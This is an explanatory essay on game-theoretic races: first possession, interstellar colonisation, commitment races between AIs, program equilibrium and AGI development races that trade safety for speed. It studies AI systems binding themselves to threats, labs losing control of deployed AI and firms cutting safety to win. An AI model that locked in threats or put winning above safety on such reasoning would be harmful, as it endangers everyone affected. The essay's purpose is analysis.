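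Leaving the purpose open therefore changes what the rivals waste, but not necessarily how much. It saves a lot only if there is a limit to how much faster spending can make them. If spending more than 5% of all resources makes an actor no faster, both spend 5% and are equally likely to go first, so each has an expected payoff of 0.45.

Economists have studied the same waste in the rule of *first possession*, under which whoever first takes an unowned thing owns it. The rule has a long history in law and philosophy. John Locke held that people could acquire land by mixing their labour with it, and under that theory colonists could claim land where Native Americans already lived. The encyclopedia entry *Original Assignment of Private Property* reports that many economists have criticised the rule as inefficient.

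Yoram Barzel showed in 1968 that rivals for an unclaimed innovation will introduce it too early. The same reasoning applies to land. Suppose a plot costs $1,000 to settle and would earn $10 this year, with earnings growing by 3% a year and an interest rate of 5%. A secure owner would wait about 54 years, until the plot earned $50 a year, enough to cover the interest on the $1,000. The right to do this is worth $103 today. If the plot instead goes to whoever settles it first, and anyone who comes second gets nothing, somebody will settle it as soon as doing so breaks even, which is in year 23. The settler then gains nothing, and the $103 is lost.

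*The Race for Property Rights* (Anderson and Hill, 1990) applied this argument to homesteading, in which the United States gave public land to people who settled it. A settler with lower costs than everyone else loses less of the land's value. If one person can settle the plot for $800, that person can wait until just before year 23, and keeps $63 of the $119 the plot would have been worth to a secure owner with the same costs. A strong leader in a race for resources would likewise keep part of its advantage.

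Some rules of first possession also prevent claimants from leaving the purpose open. Homesteaders had to live on their land and farm it. When two companies drill into the same pool of oil, each owns only what it has brought to the surface, so each pumps as fast as it can. To claim first and decide on a use later, A needs to own the pool itself. Anderson and Hill say in *Establishing Property Rights in Energy* that efficient use requires well-defined, enforced and transferable rights.

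The remedy is to assign ownership before the race begins. If the government auctions the plot today, bidders will pay up to $103, and the winner will wait until year 54 to settle it. A lottery would prevent the waste just as well, but the $103 would go to the winner instead of the public.

But a government can't allot what it doesn't know will be valuable. The deep-sea floor was once worthless, and nobody knew that the radio spectrum existed. A government also has to enforce titles soon after granting them, because a long gap invites violence between the owners on paper and the people on the land. Finally, would-be owners may compete for political favour instead. The United States originally sold much of its public land at auction. Anderson and Martin (1987) report that by 1923 it had also given away nearly 592 million acres to individuals, railroads and states, mostly after 1862, and that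 much of this went to politically favoured groups.

### A race between the stars

There may be no government in space to allot resources. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models colonists who spread from star to star by launching probes, or "seeds". A seed that reaches an empty system starts a colony, which grows for a while and then launches its own seeds. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of an unsettled star, particularly against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light, so the first to land keeps it.

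Suppose each journey covers 50 light years at half the speed of light, and so takes a century. Colonists who stop for 50 years before launching again advance 50 light years every 150 years. Colonists who stop for 150 years, perhaps because they are enjoying what they have built, advance the same distance every 250 years. After 30,000 years, the faster group is 10,000 light years out and the slower group is 6,000 light years out. The faster group owns everything in between, even if it was a tiny minority at the start.

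Let x be the length of a journey and T the time from one landing to the next. Let R be the resources a colony has available when it launches, C the cost of a seed, and M the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive. Selection favours the colonists with the highest speed x/T, provided that

R/(C × M) ≥ 1,

which means that at least one seed from each colony survives to start another. At the very front, the average is exactly one. If two survived, the colonists could have launched earlier, with fewer seeds, and pulled ahead.

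Colonists at the front will also spend enormous resources on tougher seeds. If seeds face a constant risk per light year and only one in a trillion survives the journey, halving the risk lets one in a million survive, so it is worth spending up to a million times as much on each seed. A colony that wanted to save its star for later would lose to one that spent everything on launching, so an actor that saves its resources while its values are still open would lose the race.

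The paper's title suggests that the race would destroy most of what space has to offer, but Hanson doesn't estimate how much. In his model, the race could destroy nearly everything or a very small part, because colonists abandon whatever doesn't help them grow quickly and may leave large regions with vast unused resources behind the frontier.

Physics limits how much speed colonists can gain by using more energy. The table gives the energy needed to accelerate a probe, as a multiple of the energy in its mass, and how far behind a beam of light the probe would arrive.

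| Probe speed, as a share of light speed | Energy needed | Delay over 100 light years | Delay over 2.5 million light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 | 11 years | 280,000 years |
| 99% | 6.1 | 1 year | 25,000 years |
| 99.9% | 21 | 37 days | 2,500 years |
| 99.99% | 70 | 4 days | 250 years |

Between nearby stars, the last step in the table more than triples the energy and saves about a month. It saves much more on the way to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. Even at 99.99% of light speed, a probe weighing a thousand tonnes would need only as much energy as the Sun gives off in 16 milliseconds. If the probe had to carry its own fuel for braking, this would rise to about two seconds, assuming a perfect engine. Sending one probe with braking fuel to each of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies would take the Sun's total output for about 1,500 years, and the Sun will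 shine for billions of years.

Those figures leave out engine inefficiency and collisions with dust, which could destroy a probe at such speeds, but they still suggest that a race for speed alone need not consume much. *Relativistic Colonization* summarises an earlier argument that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Long journeys would also weaken the selection in Hanson's model. *Space races* points out that Hanson assumes many generations of short journeys, which give evolution time to work, whereas long-range settlement needs only a few generations.

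The waste could still be large if the number of ships matters as well as their speed. Suppose A and B each own half of one galaxy and are contesting a second, and each one's share of the second depends on how many ships it sends. By the formula for effort contests, each uses up a quarter of a galaxy's resources, half of what it owns. Whether extra ships would help depends on how easily the first to arrive can hold a system.

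Some people who think about space warfare expect defence to be much easier than attack, and a commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance of this at about 80%. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the EA Forum, estimates that an attacker would need about five times as much energy as the defender, and possibly twenty times as much. The attacker must strike from light years away without knowing what defences it will meet, while the defender can repair damage using the energy of its own star. But the essay applies this ratio only to a system that already has a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of solar panels orbiting its star. For perhaps the first twenty years after landing, attack would probably be easier, so arriving a few years early might not be enough to keep a claim.

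In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that colonists' behavior depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. An agreement made before anyone leaves could prevent selection from shaping that behavior.

### Head starts closer to home

Competition for the long-term future may be decided before anyone leaves the solar system. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates that about 70% of the chance to determine that future lies in competition on Earth, about 30% in competition for the Sun's energy, and almost none in the race to other stars. Whoever controlled most of the Sun's energy could stop others from launching spacecraft there.

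A Dyson swarm could help build itself, since its first panels would power the mining and manufacturing of more. In the essay's example, an initial array grows about 80-fold in four years, so a rival that started four years late would have to invest $40 billion to match an original investment of $500 million. At that rate, a one-year lead gives a threefold advantage while both keep growing. Building thin panels beside a distant asteroid might also hide the project for a time, although the essay gives this only a 20% chance of working.

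These numbers are rough. The essay's estimate for a full swarm is 20 to 60 years, and its author concedes in the comments that this is a subjective judgement based mostly on unpublished modelling. One commenter objects that every power with the technology would start at once, because none could risk losing a year. A large first-mover advantage would then lead to an early, crowded race instead of a single winner. Another commenter suggests that growth on Earth could already give one side a decisive lead.

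Even a completed swarm might not secure its owner's claim to sunlight, because a latecomer could place its panels nearer the Sun and shade the earlier ones. Rivals might therefore keep moving inwards until the heat became too much for their panels.

Forethought, the research organisation that published MacAskill's essay on lock-in, has considered the stage before this. In a November 2026 episode announced in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. A country that industrialised space first could take scarce orbital slots, improve its designs through more attempts, and build from material already in space. They also ask whether the United States could shut rivals out altogether, and how they might respond with jamming, hacking, lasers or strikes on launch sites.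 Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to dominate space but refrain from using it.

The three accounts make different assumptions about what turns a head start into a lasting claim:

| | Defence | Speed | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | The first to land keeps the star | The fastest sustainable frontier wins | Nobody can enforce title to unsettled stars |
| *3 stages of competition for the long term future* | Strong once a Dyson swarm exists, weak before | Growth near the Sun matters more than travel speed | Existing law permits mining and solar construction |
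| Forethought | Rivals could attack from the ground | Launch capacity matters most | A leader might exclude others by force |

Existing law does little to slow such a race. American law and the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for space exploration, let companies mine asteroids and sell what they extract. As with oil, this rewards whoever extracts first. *How to make the future better* gives the ability to grab unowned resources in the solar system as one reason space governance could be important.

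A and B could try to divide space before either had the power to take it, and bind themselves to respect the division. Christiano thought it would be hard to understand space settlement well enough to agree directly on who gets what. Agreeing on a decision process flexible enough to handle surprises might be easier. Christiano expected strong coordination of some kind before anyone settled other stars. He imagined people having ten years or more to deliberate, but on reflection doubted that they would get that long. The most likely outcome seemed to be that AI systems would quickly negotiate agreements protecting those who wanted to think slowly. A could then decide its values later, but it would have to agree on terms with B first.

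## Rushing to make commitments before thinking them through

Before A and B agree on terms, each can try to dictate them by committing to a demand, for example by building a machine like the one in the first section, which carries out threats without reconsidering. If A's machine will wreck the disputed resources unless A gets 80% of them, and B learns of this before building its own, B does best to accept 20%. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) traces the idea to Thomas Schelling, who observed in the 1950s that a player can gain by limiting its own options, for example by giving an agent irrevocable instructions.

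### The advantage of committing first

The standard example comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm sets its output before another. Suppose two firms produce the same good at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their combined output. If they choose their output at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If firm 1 can commit first to making 6 units, firm 2 earns the most by making 3. The price is then 3, so firm 1 earns 18 and firm 2 earns 9.

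The commitment has to be binding, because once firm 2 has settled on 3 units, firm 1 would earn more by cutting its own output to 4.5. If firm 2 expected that cut, it would produce more than 3 units.

If both firms commit to 6 units, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

| | Firm 2 waits | Firm 2 commits to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 waits** | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| **Firm 1 commits to 6** | 18, 9 | 0, 0 |

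Each firm wants to commit if the other waits, and to wait if the other commits. Game theorists call this Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other does so at the same time. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm commits 18% of the time and has an expected payoff of 14.7, less than the 16 it would get if neither firm could commit.

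The danger of rushing to commit grows with the size of the demand. Suppose A and B split the resources evenly if both wait, one gets the share it demands if it alone commits, and they fight until nothing is left if both commit.

| Share demanded | Chance that each commits | Chance of a fight | Average share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 4% | 48% |
| 80% | 60% | 36% | 32% |
| 90% | 80% | 64% | 18% |

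### Why thinking longer can be a handicap

The players in these tables understand the game and know what they want. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) worries that advanced AIs would commit before they understood the game or what they wanted. He starts with agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to any threat it believes, however unfair. Among such agents, whoever commits first largely controls what the others do.

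A's commitment influences B only if B learns of it, or works out that A must have made it, before making its own. A can therefore commit "first" without committing earlier in time. Learning more about a rival can leave an agent worse off. If B discovers that A has bound itself to demand 80%, B will settle for 20%. But if B had already bound itself to refuse anything less than half, and A had known this, A would have had nothing to gain from the demand.

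Each agent therefore has a reason to bind itself while it is still ignorant, even though all would do better if everyone learned more first. In the preemption games, haste led to poor decisions, but one side moved second and adapted to the other. In a commitment race, both may bind themselves before either sees what the other has done. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, both may discover that their demands conflict when it is too late to change them.

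They could end up there even if both wanted to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One bases its definition on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

These can clash. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and A has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its maximum, which is 33 for A and 67 for B. If A has committed to fighting for the Nash division and B for the Kalai–Smorodinsky division, they go to war even though each is asking only for what it considers fair.

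Greater intelligence might not prevent rushed commitments, because an AI is under pressure to commit early, when it knows least. AIs could also bind themselves more easily than people, by changing their own code. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how that would have gone if she could have made the threat binding. Kokotajlo described the post's claims as weakly held and was not certain that the problem was a big one.

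### When flexibility is worth more

An agent that commits early also gives up the option value of waiting. In the Stackelberg example, suppose demand is equally likely to be weak or strong, so that the 12 in the price formula is either 6 or 18. A firm that waits learns which it is before choosing its output. Surplus goods are costly to dispose of, so the price can fall below zero.

The leader's best commitment is still 6 units, which earns it nothing if demand is weak and 36 if demand is strong. The follower produces nothing if demand is weak and 6 units if it is strong, so it earns the same as the leader in both cases. Each expects to earn 18, so the leader no longer has an advantage. If both wait, each expects to earn 20, so neither wants to commit.

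Spencer and Brander (1992) made this comparison in *Pre-commitment and flexibility* for a firm that can move first. Ruble (2016), in *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty*, reports that they found such a firm gives up its lead if demand is volatile enough. In the example, the firm does so when demand can swing by more than about 4.2 in either direction.

In *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games*, Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) proposed two models in which either firm can lead. In the first, a firm that moves early fixes its output immediately, without knowing whether the other is doing the same. The collision in the Chicken table is therefore possible, but the theory predicts that one firm will lead. In the second, the firms announce when they will produce, see each other's announcements, and only then choose how much to produce. Two early movers can therefore adjust to each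 other and earn 16 each.

Adding uncertain demand to the version with announcements gives these expected earnings:

| Possible swing in demand | Both early | Early alone | Late alone | Both late | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 18 | 9 | 16 | Both early |
| 5 either way | 16 | 18 | 15.3 | 18.8 | Both early or both late |
| 6 either way | 16 | 18 | 18 | 20 | Both late |

The middle row is a stag hunt, in which both firms would rather wait.

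Dewit and Leahy (2006), in *Investment timing under uncertainty in oligopoly*, found the same pattern for firms building capacity. If firms can fix their final capacity at once, one may invest before the other. If construction takes time and firms can revise their plans, they either both invest early, mainly to defend themselves, or both wait. For example, the chemical company Kerr-McGee announced an expansion before Du Pont had finished building, which forced Du Pont to revise its plans. A and B would therefore be safer if early commitments were visible and could still be adjusted for a while.

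Uncertainty also discourages commitments that become binding immediately. Sadanand and Sadanand (1996) found in *Firm scale and the endogenous timing of entry* that two identical firms become less likely to enter a market early as uncertainty grows. In the Chicken game, a possible swing of 3 in demand cuts each firm's chance of committing from 18% to 8%.

A firm may also be able to commit to a minimum and add to it later. In Ruble's example, the firm commits only to the capacity it would want as leader if demand were low. With demand of 6 or 18, that is 3 units. Its expected profit is then 20.25, slightly more than the 20 it would get if both firms waited, and it can still add capacity if demand is high.

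The value of flexibility to A depends on what A is uncertain about. If more resources would help A whatever it ended up valuing, further moral reflection would not change its demand, so uncertainty about its own values gives it little reason to delay. A has more reason to delay if it doesn't know which demands B has bound itself to resist, because making one of those demands could start a war.

People seem less keen to lead than the theory predicts. In *To commit or not to commit*, players could fix their output early, as in the first version of Hamilton and Slutsky's game. Leader-and-follower outcomes were extremely rare, partly because followers learned to punish leaders who took too much and reward those who held back. *Endogenous timing in duopoly* (Fonseca, Müller and Normann, 2005) tested the version with announcements. The theory predicts that both players will choose the early period,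 but a substantial proportion chose the late one.

### Refusing to give in

A victim who might punish the leader also weakens Kokotajlo's first premise. Some readers of the post replied that a sensible agent would reject unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose A demands 80 of 100 units and B thinks 50 would be fair. B can accept with a probability just below 62.5% (50/80). A then gets slightly less than 50 on average, so it gains nothing by demanding 80, no matter how early it does so.

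This policy also does less damage than a promise of war when the two sides honestly disagree about fairness. In the earlier example, A thought B was entitled to 50 units, and B wanted 67. A would now accept B's demand about 75% of the time, so the chance of a fight would be about 25% instead of 100%.

This policy hurts B if A has already committed to demanding 80, because B sometimes refuses and so gets 12.5 units on average instead of 20. An agent that cares only about consequences would abandon the policy at that point, so B has to bind itself to the policy before it learns of A's demand. Meanwhile, A may have bound itself to keep demanding 80, hoping that most rivals will give in. Both would then have committed early again, based on guesses about each other.

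B could instead refuse to look. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither gains by throwing away the steering wheel, because the other cannot see that it is gone and react. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could similarly avoid predicting its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

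Not knowing what B will demand is also risky, because A can't then adjust its own demands to avoid a conflict. But A could still study ethics, science and the theory of bargaining first, and put off working out what B is likely to demand. Most of its deliberation would then not weaken its bargaining position, as long as B could not force A to hear its demands.

### Commitments that depend on the other side's

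In the first section's game with a leader's share of 90%, A gained nothing by binding itself to wait, because B would then lock in. A needs a commitment to wait that applies only if B makes the same commitment. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) showed how computer programs could make such commitments. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. A's program waits if B's is an exact copy of it, and otherwise locks in.

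If B submits the same program, both wait and get 80. If B submits anything else, A's program locks in, and B gets at most 50. Neither gains by deviating, so waiting together becomes an equilibrium even though they play only once. The programs let each player punish the other for defecting, as repetition does in other games.

People can do something similar by hiring representatives. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a divorcing couple in which each spouse can choose a flexible or a tough lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible ones cooperate only with other flexible ones. So choosing a flexible lawyer is safe, and if both spouses do so, they reach a cooperative settlement.

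Conditional commitments can contradict each other, though. Suppose two shops both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, since each would have to be $50 below the other. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other's fixed wording instead of the resulting price.

A practical weakness of Tennenholtz's program is that it defects against a cooperative program that differs from it by one character. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) looked for programs that cooperate more widely. In one approach, each program simulates the other and copies its action. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each occasionally cooperates without running the simulation, which ends the chain.

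Programs could also help when A and B hide information from each other. Suppose A believes there is an 80% chance that B is weak and would have a 30% chance of winning a war, and a 20% chance that B is strong and would have a 70% chance. War costs each side a tenth of the prize. A does best to offer B 20% of the prize, which a weak B accepts and a strong B rejects, so there is a 20% chance of war. A strong B could prevent this by letting inspectors confirm its strength, but they might also discover where its defences are vulnerable.

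DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) analyse a similar case in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*. In their model, B's program can reveal its secrets only to a program committed to not exploiting them and to accepting an agreed settlement. B can then prove its strength safely, and both sides avoid the war. Each side must be able to verify the other's program and the secrets it reveals, which no government or company can do today.

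### Choosing among conditional commitments

The same power to punish can support very unequal deals. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome of independent choices that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself against a rival trying to minimize its payoff. Kalai and colleagues extended this to outcomes that require a coin toss neither player can bias.

In the 90% game, B can guarantee itself at most 50. A could submit a program that gives B slightly more than 50 and A nearly 85, and locks in if B's program refuses. If B sees this program before choosing its own, B does best to accept. B could have done the same to A by submitting its program first, so the two are racing again, this time over the terms of cooperation.

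Making demands conditional may not end this race. Each side could promise to drop its demand for 60% if the other's demand turned out to be incompatible. But as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, each may keep its demand unconditional for fear that the other would exploit the promise by demanding a lot.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows that programs can fail to agree even when they can read each other perfectly. In one example, two people's AI assistants are choosing a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, both people get nothing. If each person expects the other's program to yield to a stubborn one, both submit stubborn programs and the meeting never happens.

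One remedy is to add a renegotiation step. The programs first work out what would happen if both followed their original instructions. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise, they follow the original instructions. The stubborn assistants could then agree on the third slot, which gives each person 1 instead of nothing.

Falling back in this way needn't weaken either side's bargaining position, because the rival gets no more than it would have got by conceding. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players will accept such a fallback under certain assumptions, including that each is sure the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The fallback limits the harm from a clash but does not settle who gets the better slot. If clashes do less harm, players may make bolder demands.

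Someone could instead restrict which commitments the players may make. In a preliminary paper, *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) proves that a suitable set of rules can always produce an efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. But A and B would first have to agree on the rules, and each would prefer rules that favoured it.

Some useful commitments may have to come early. An AI could adopt a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal whose only purpose is to attract threats. A rival would then threaten that goal instead of something the AI's owners care about, and little would be lost if it carried out the threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this may work only if the AI adopts the goal before it makes any other bargaining commitment. So A might need to decide early how to limit the damage from a fight, even if it puts off deciding what to demand.

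## When the damage from haste falls on everyone

In most of the races described so far, an actor that moved too soon mainly hurt itself. If A locked in badly chosen values, B still had its own share of the resources and could use it well. But if A deployed an AI system too soon and lost control of it, the damage might reach B too. In some models, fear of such a shared disaster makes both actors more careful, but in others it has no effect, however terrible the disaster would be.

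### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that many later ones build on. It works like Emery-Xu and colleagues' two-state race and has the same payoffs, but any number of teams can compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is again the chance that it avoids a disaster, and e is the teams' enmity towards each other.

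If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of

μ/(e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. It also makes a disaster likelier if the team wins, which happens one time in n. At the formula's safety level, these two effects balance. With μ at 1 and enmity at its maximum of 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams an 80% risk. If enmity is 0.5, the risk is zero with two teams and 60% with five.

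Armstrong and colleagues set the value of a disaster at 0. If a disaster is instead worth −D to every team, the safety level becomes μ(1 + D)/(e × n). A larger D raises what a team risks by cutting its own safety, but it doesn't change what the team gains by beating an equally careful rival, because the disaster would be as likely and as bad whichever of them won. With five bitter rivals and μ at 1, a D of 4 makes everyone choose full safety. As μ shrinks, smaller cuts in safety decide the race, so it takes a larger D to keep the teams careful, and when μ is zero no D is large enough.

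### When restraint can hold

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives two countries a simpler choice between a cautious pace and an accelerated one. Accelerating makes a country more likely to beat a cautious rival, but if either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm c. For example, suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a cautious country has a 25% chance of beating an accelerating one.

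| Expected harm | Accelerate alone | Both cautious | Both accelerate | Cautious alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 10 | Stag hunt |

Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%. With an 80-point difference between the prizes, that is worth 20 points, so joint restraint is an equilibrium if the expected harm, c, is above 20. In general, c has to exceed (0.5 − x) × (first prize − second prize), where x is a cautious country's chance of winning when its rival accelerates. But if one country accelerates, the other should too, however large c is, because it will suffer the harm either way and gains 20 points by keeping up.

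Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds and a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each. Suppose that chance is 10%, progress before AGI is worth the same at either pace, and each country will accelerate permanently if the other does. A country then gains from accelerating first only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, so restraint can hold when the harm is above 2 instead of 20. The threat works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration.

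In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Root finds that adding cumulative existential risks could make cooperation possible.

A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, expresses the condition as a probability. If a disaster is k times as bad as victory is good, a country whose rival holds back should also hold back when the chance of disaster is above 1/(1 + k). The threshold is 10% when k is 9 and 1% when k is 99. The author points out that it doesn't depend on how bad losing to the rival would be, since a rival that holds back can't win.

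Fear of losing still affects how much trust a country needs. Suppose a disaster is 9 times as bad as victory is good and has a 20% chance of happening. If defeat is as bad as victory is good, a country should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. That threshold rises to 71% if defeat is five times as bad.

### Whether a second reckless actor adds to the danger

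The RAND report and the LessWrong essay both assume that the danger is the same whether one country races or two do. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, examines how much this assumption matters. Each player chooses whether to start a process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. Suppose starting it is worth 1 to whoever does so and causes expected damage of 1.5 to each player. If the damage from two processes adds up, starting one is a mistake whatever the other player does. If the second process does no further damage, the game is a stag hunt, and a player whose rival has already started is better off starting too.

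Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Once one neighbour lights candles, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. It would be odd for both to light candles when both could refrain, but they might do it out of habit if they had always lit smaller, safer ones.

Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between the two extremes. If the danger is that nobody can control such a technology, a second project adds little risk. But if each project has an independent 10% chance of a fatal mistake, the chance that at least one of two projects makes one is 19%, and a rival's recklessness hardly justifies being reckless too. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) similarly finds that premature deployment is more likely when companies' technologies are more alike.

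Restraint can even be the best response to a rival that races, if the careful side might still win. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each race or pause. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's choice, and is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. In one version, the winner takes everything, and a racing state has an 82% chance of beating an equally capable one that pauses. By their formulas, both states pausing is an equilibrium if a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, a state should pause even against a racing rival, because it still has an 18% chance of winning safely.

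A large lead can make the two states choose differently. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused, and a disaster is three times as bad as victory is good. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard races. A "pause" in this model still ends with one state winning, so the results support slow, careful development better than they support a permanent ban.

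All these comparisons take the rival's choice as given. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a country that treats its rival's speed as fixed underestimates the danger of its own speed.

### More companies in the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the winner can expect winning to leave it worse off.

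To see how this can be rational, suppose AGI would be worth 100 to the winner if it were safe, but has a 40% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 200. The winner can expect −20 and each loser −80. A firm that quits doesn't escape the disaster, so it does better to stay in and hope to win.

The critical number also determines whether limits on resources help. Giving each firm more computing power always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous in a crowded market. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded market and increase it in one with few firms.

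Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit by credibly committing to go slower, because its competitors then slow down too. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, Bueno de Mesquita says this may explain why some companies call for regulation while they race. Common rules would free each company from the pressure to sacrifice safety.

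### How the disaster cancels out

Tan applies the preemption game to a race with a shared disaster. Two actors can each pay a cost I to deploy a technology worth V. If it is safe, which has probability p, the leader gets most of the value and the follower gets a share S. If it isn't, each suffers a loss of D. Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

follower: SpV − (1 − p)D.

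The expected loss from disaster, (1 − p)D, is the same in both, so it cancels when an actor compares them. Leading is better than following once V is above

I/((1 − 2S)p),

however large D is. But the leader can expect to profit only if V is above

(I + (1 − p)D)/((1 − S)p).

With a cost of 1, a follower's share of 10%, a 50% chance of safety and a D of 20, these thresholds are 2.5 and 24.4. If the technology is worth 10, the leader expects to lose 6.5 and the follower 9.5, so each would rather lead. Tan calls the range between the thresholds the "suicide region". Doubling D leaves the lower threshold at 2.5 and raises the upper one to 46.7, so a worse disaster widens the range in which actors deploy at an expected loss.

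Tan's conclusion follows from these payoffs, but two steps in the published algebra are wrong. The printed condition for the region to exist depends on V, although neither threshold does. The correct condition is

D > IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − p)),

which in the example only requires D to be above 0.25. Tan also defines the region's width as the lower threshold minus the upper one, which is negative, and then makes a sign error that hides the mistake. The width is the upper threshold minus the lower one, or 21.9 in the example, and it grows by about 1.1 for each extra unit of D.

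The result corresponds to μ = 0 in Armstrong and colleagues' model. An actor can win the race by deploying an instant before its rival. Doing so adds almost nothing to the danger, so the actor has no reason to hold back, however large the disaster would be.

### What happens if A waits

D cancels only if B would otherwise deploy now, at the same risk. If B would hold back as long as A did, there would be no disaster, and A would get 0 by waiting instead of −6.5 by deploying. D would then lower only the payoff from deploying, so it would deter A. Tan's formula for a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't attack survives, depends on D for the same reason. A should also wait if B would deploy only after the chance of safety had risen to 90%, because A would then lose only 1.1 by following B.

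Tan defends the comparison by assuming that the race is already under way and the rival will accelerate by default. Abraham and colleagues instead model countries that have not yet chosen.

Actors who look ahead can end up in the same rush even if neither has started to hurry. Suppose V stays at 10 while safety research gradually raises p towards 100%. If A and B both waited until the technology was safe, split its value and each paid the cost, each would get 4. But once p passed 86%, A could get more than 4 by deploying alone. Expecting this, B would plan to deploy slightly earlier, A earlier still, and so on until p was only 12.5%. At that point leading and following are equally bad, and each actor can expect to lose about 17.

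This can't happen if deploying alone never becomes attractive. In the example, a lone deployer can expect a profit only when p is above 72%. If research could never get the risk of disaster below 28%, A and B could both hold back indefinitely, although rushing would also remain an equilibrium. With a D of 200, a permanent risk of 4% would be enough. So a worse disaster can help make restraint stable if some of the danger is permanent, but not if both actors expect the technology to become almost perfectly safe while going first still brings a large advantage.

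The same distinction matters for predicting the effect of a "warning shot", a limited accident that reveals the danger. Tan expects one to change little unless governments respond by changing the payoffs. Roussel and colleagues think growing awareness of the danger makes a moratorium more plausible. Tan's prediction fits actors who are sure their rival is about to deploy, but a warning could restrain actors who think their rival might also stop.

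### Actors who think they are safer

If A thinks its own system is safer than B's, a worse disaster makes A hurry more. Suppose that in a winner-takes-all version of the example, A gives its own system a 50% chance of being safe and B's 40%. A believes that going first cuts the risk of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth 2 when D is 20. Deploying subtracts only 1 from A's payoff, so A would deploy even if the technology were otherwise worthless.

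Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI as people who have justified competing this way. A warning shot would strengthen the motive by raising A's estimate of D.

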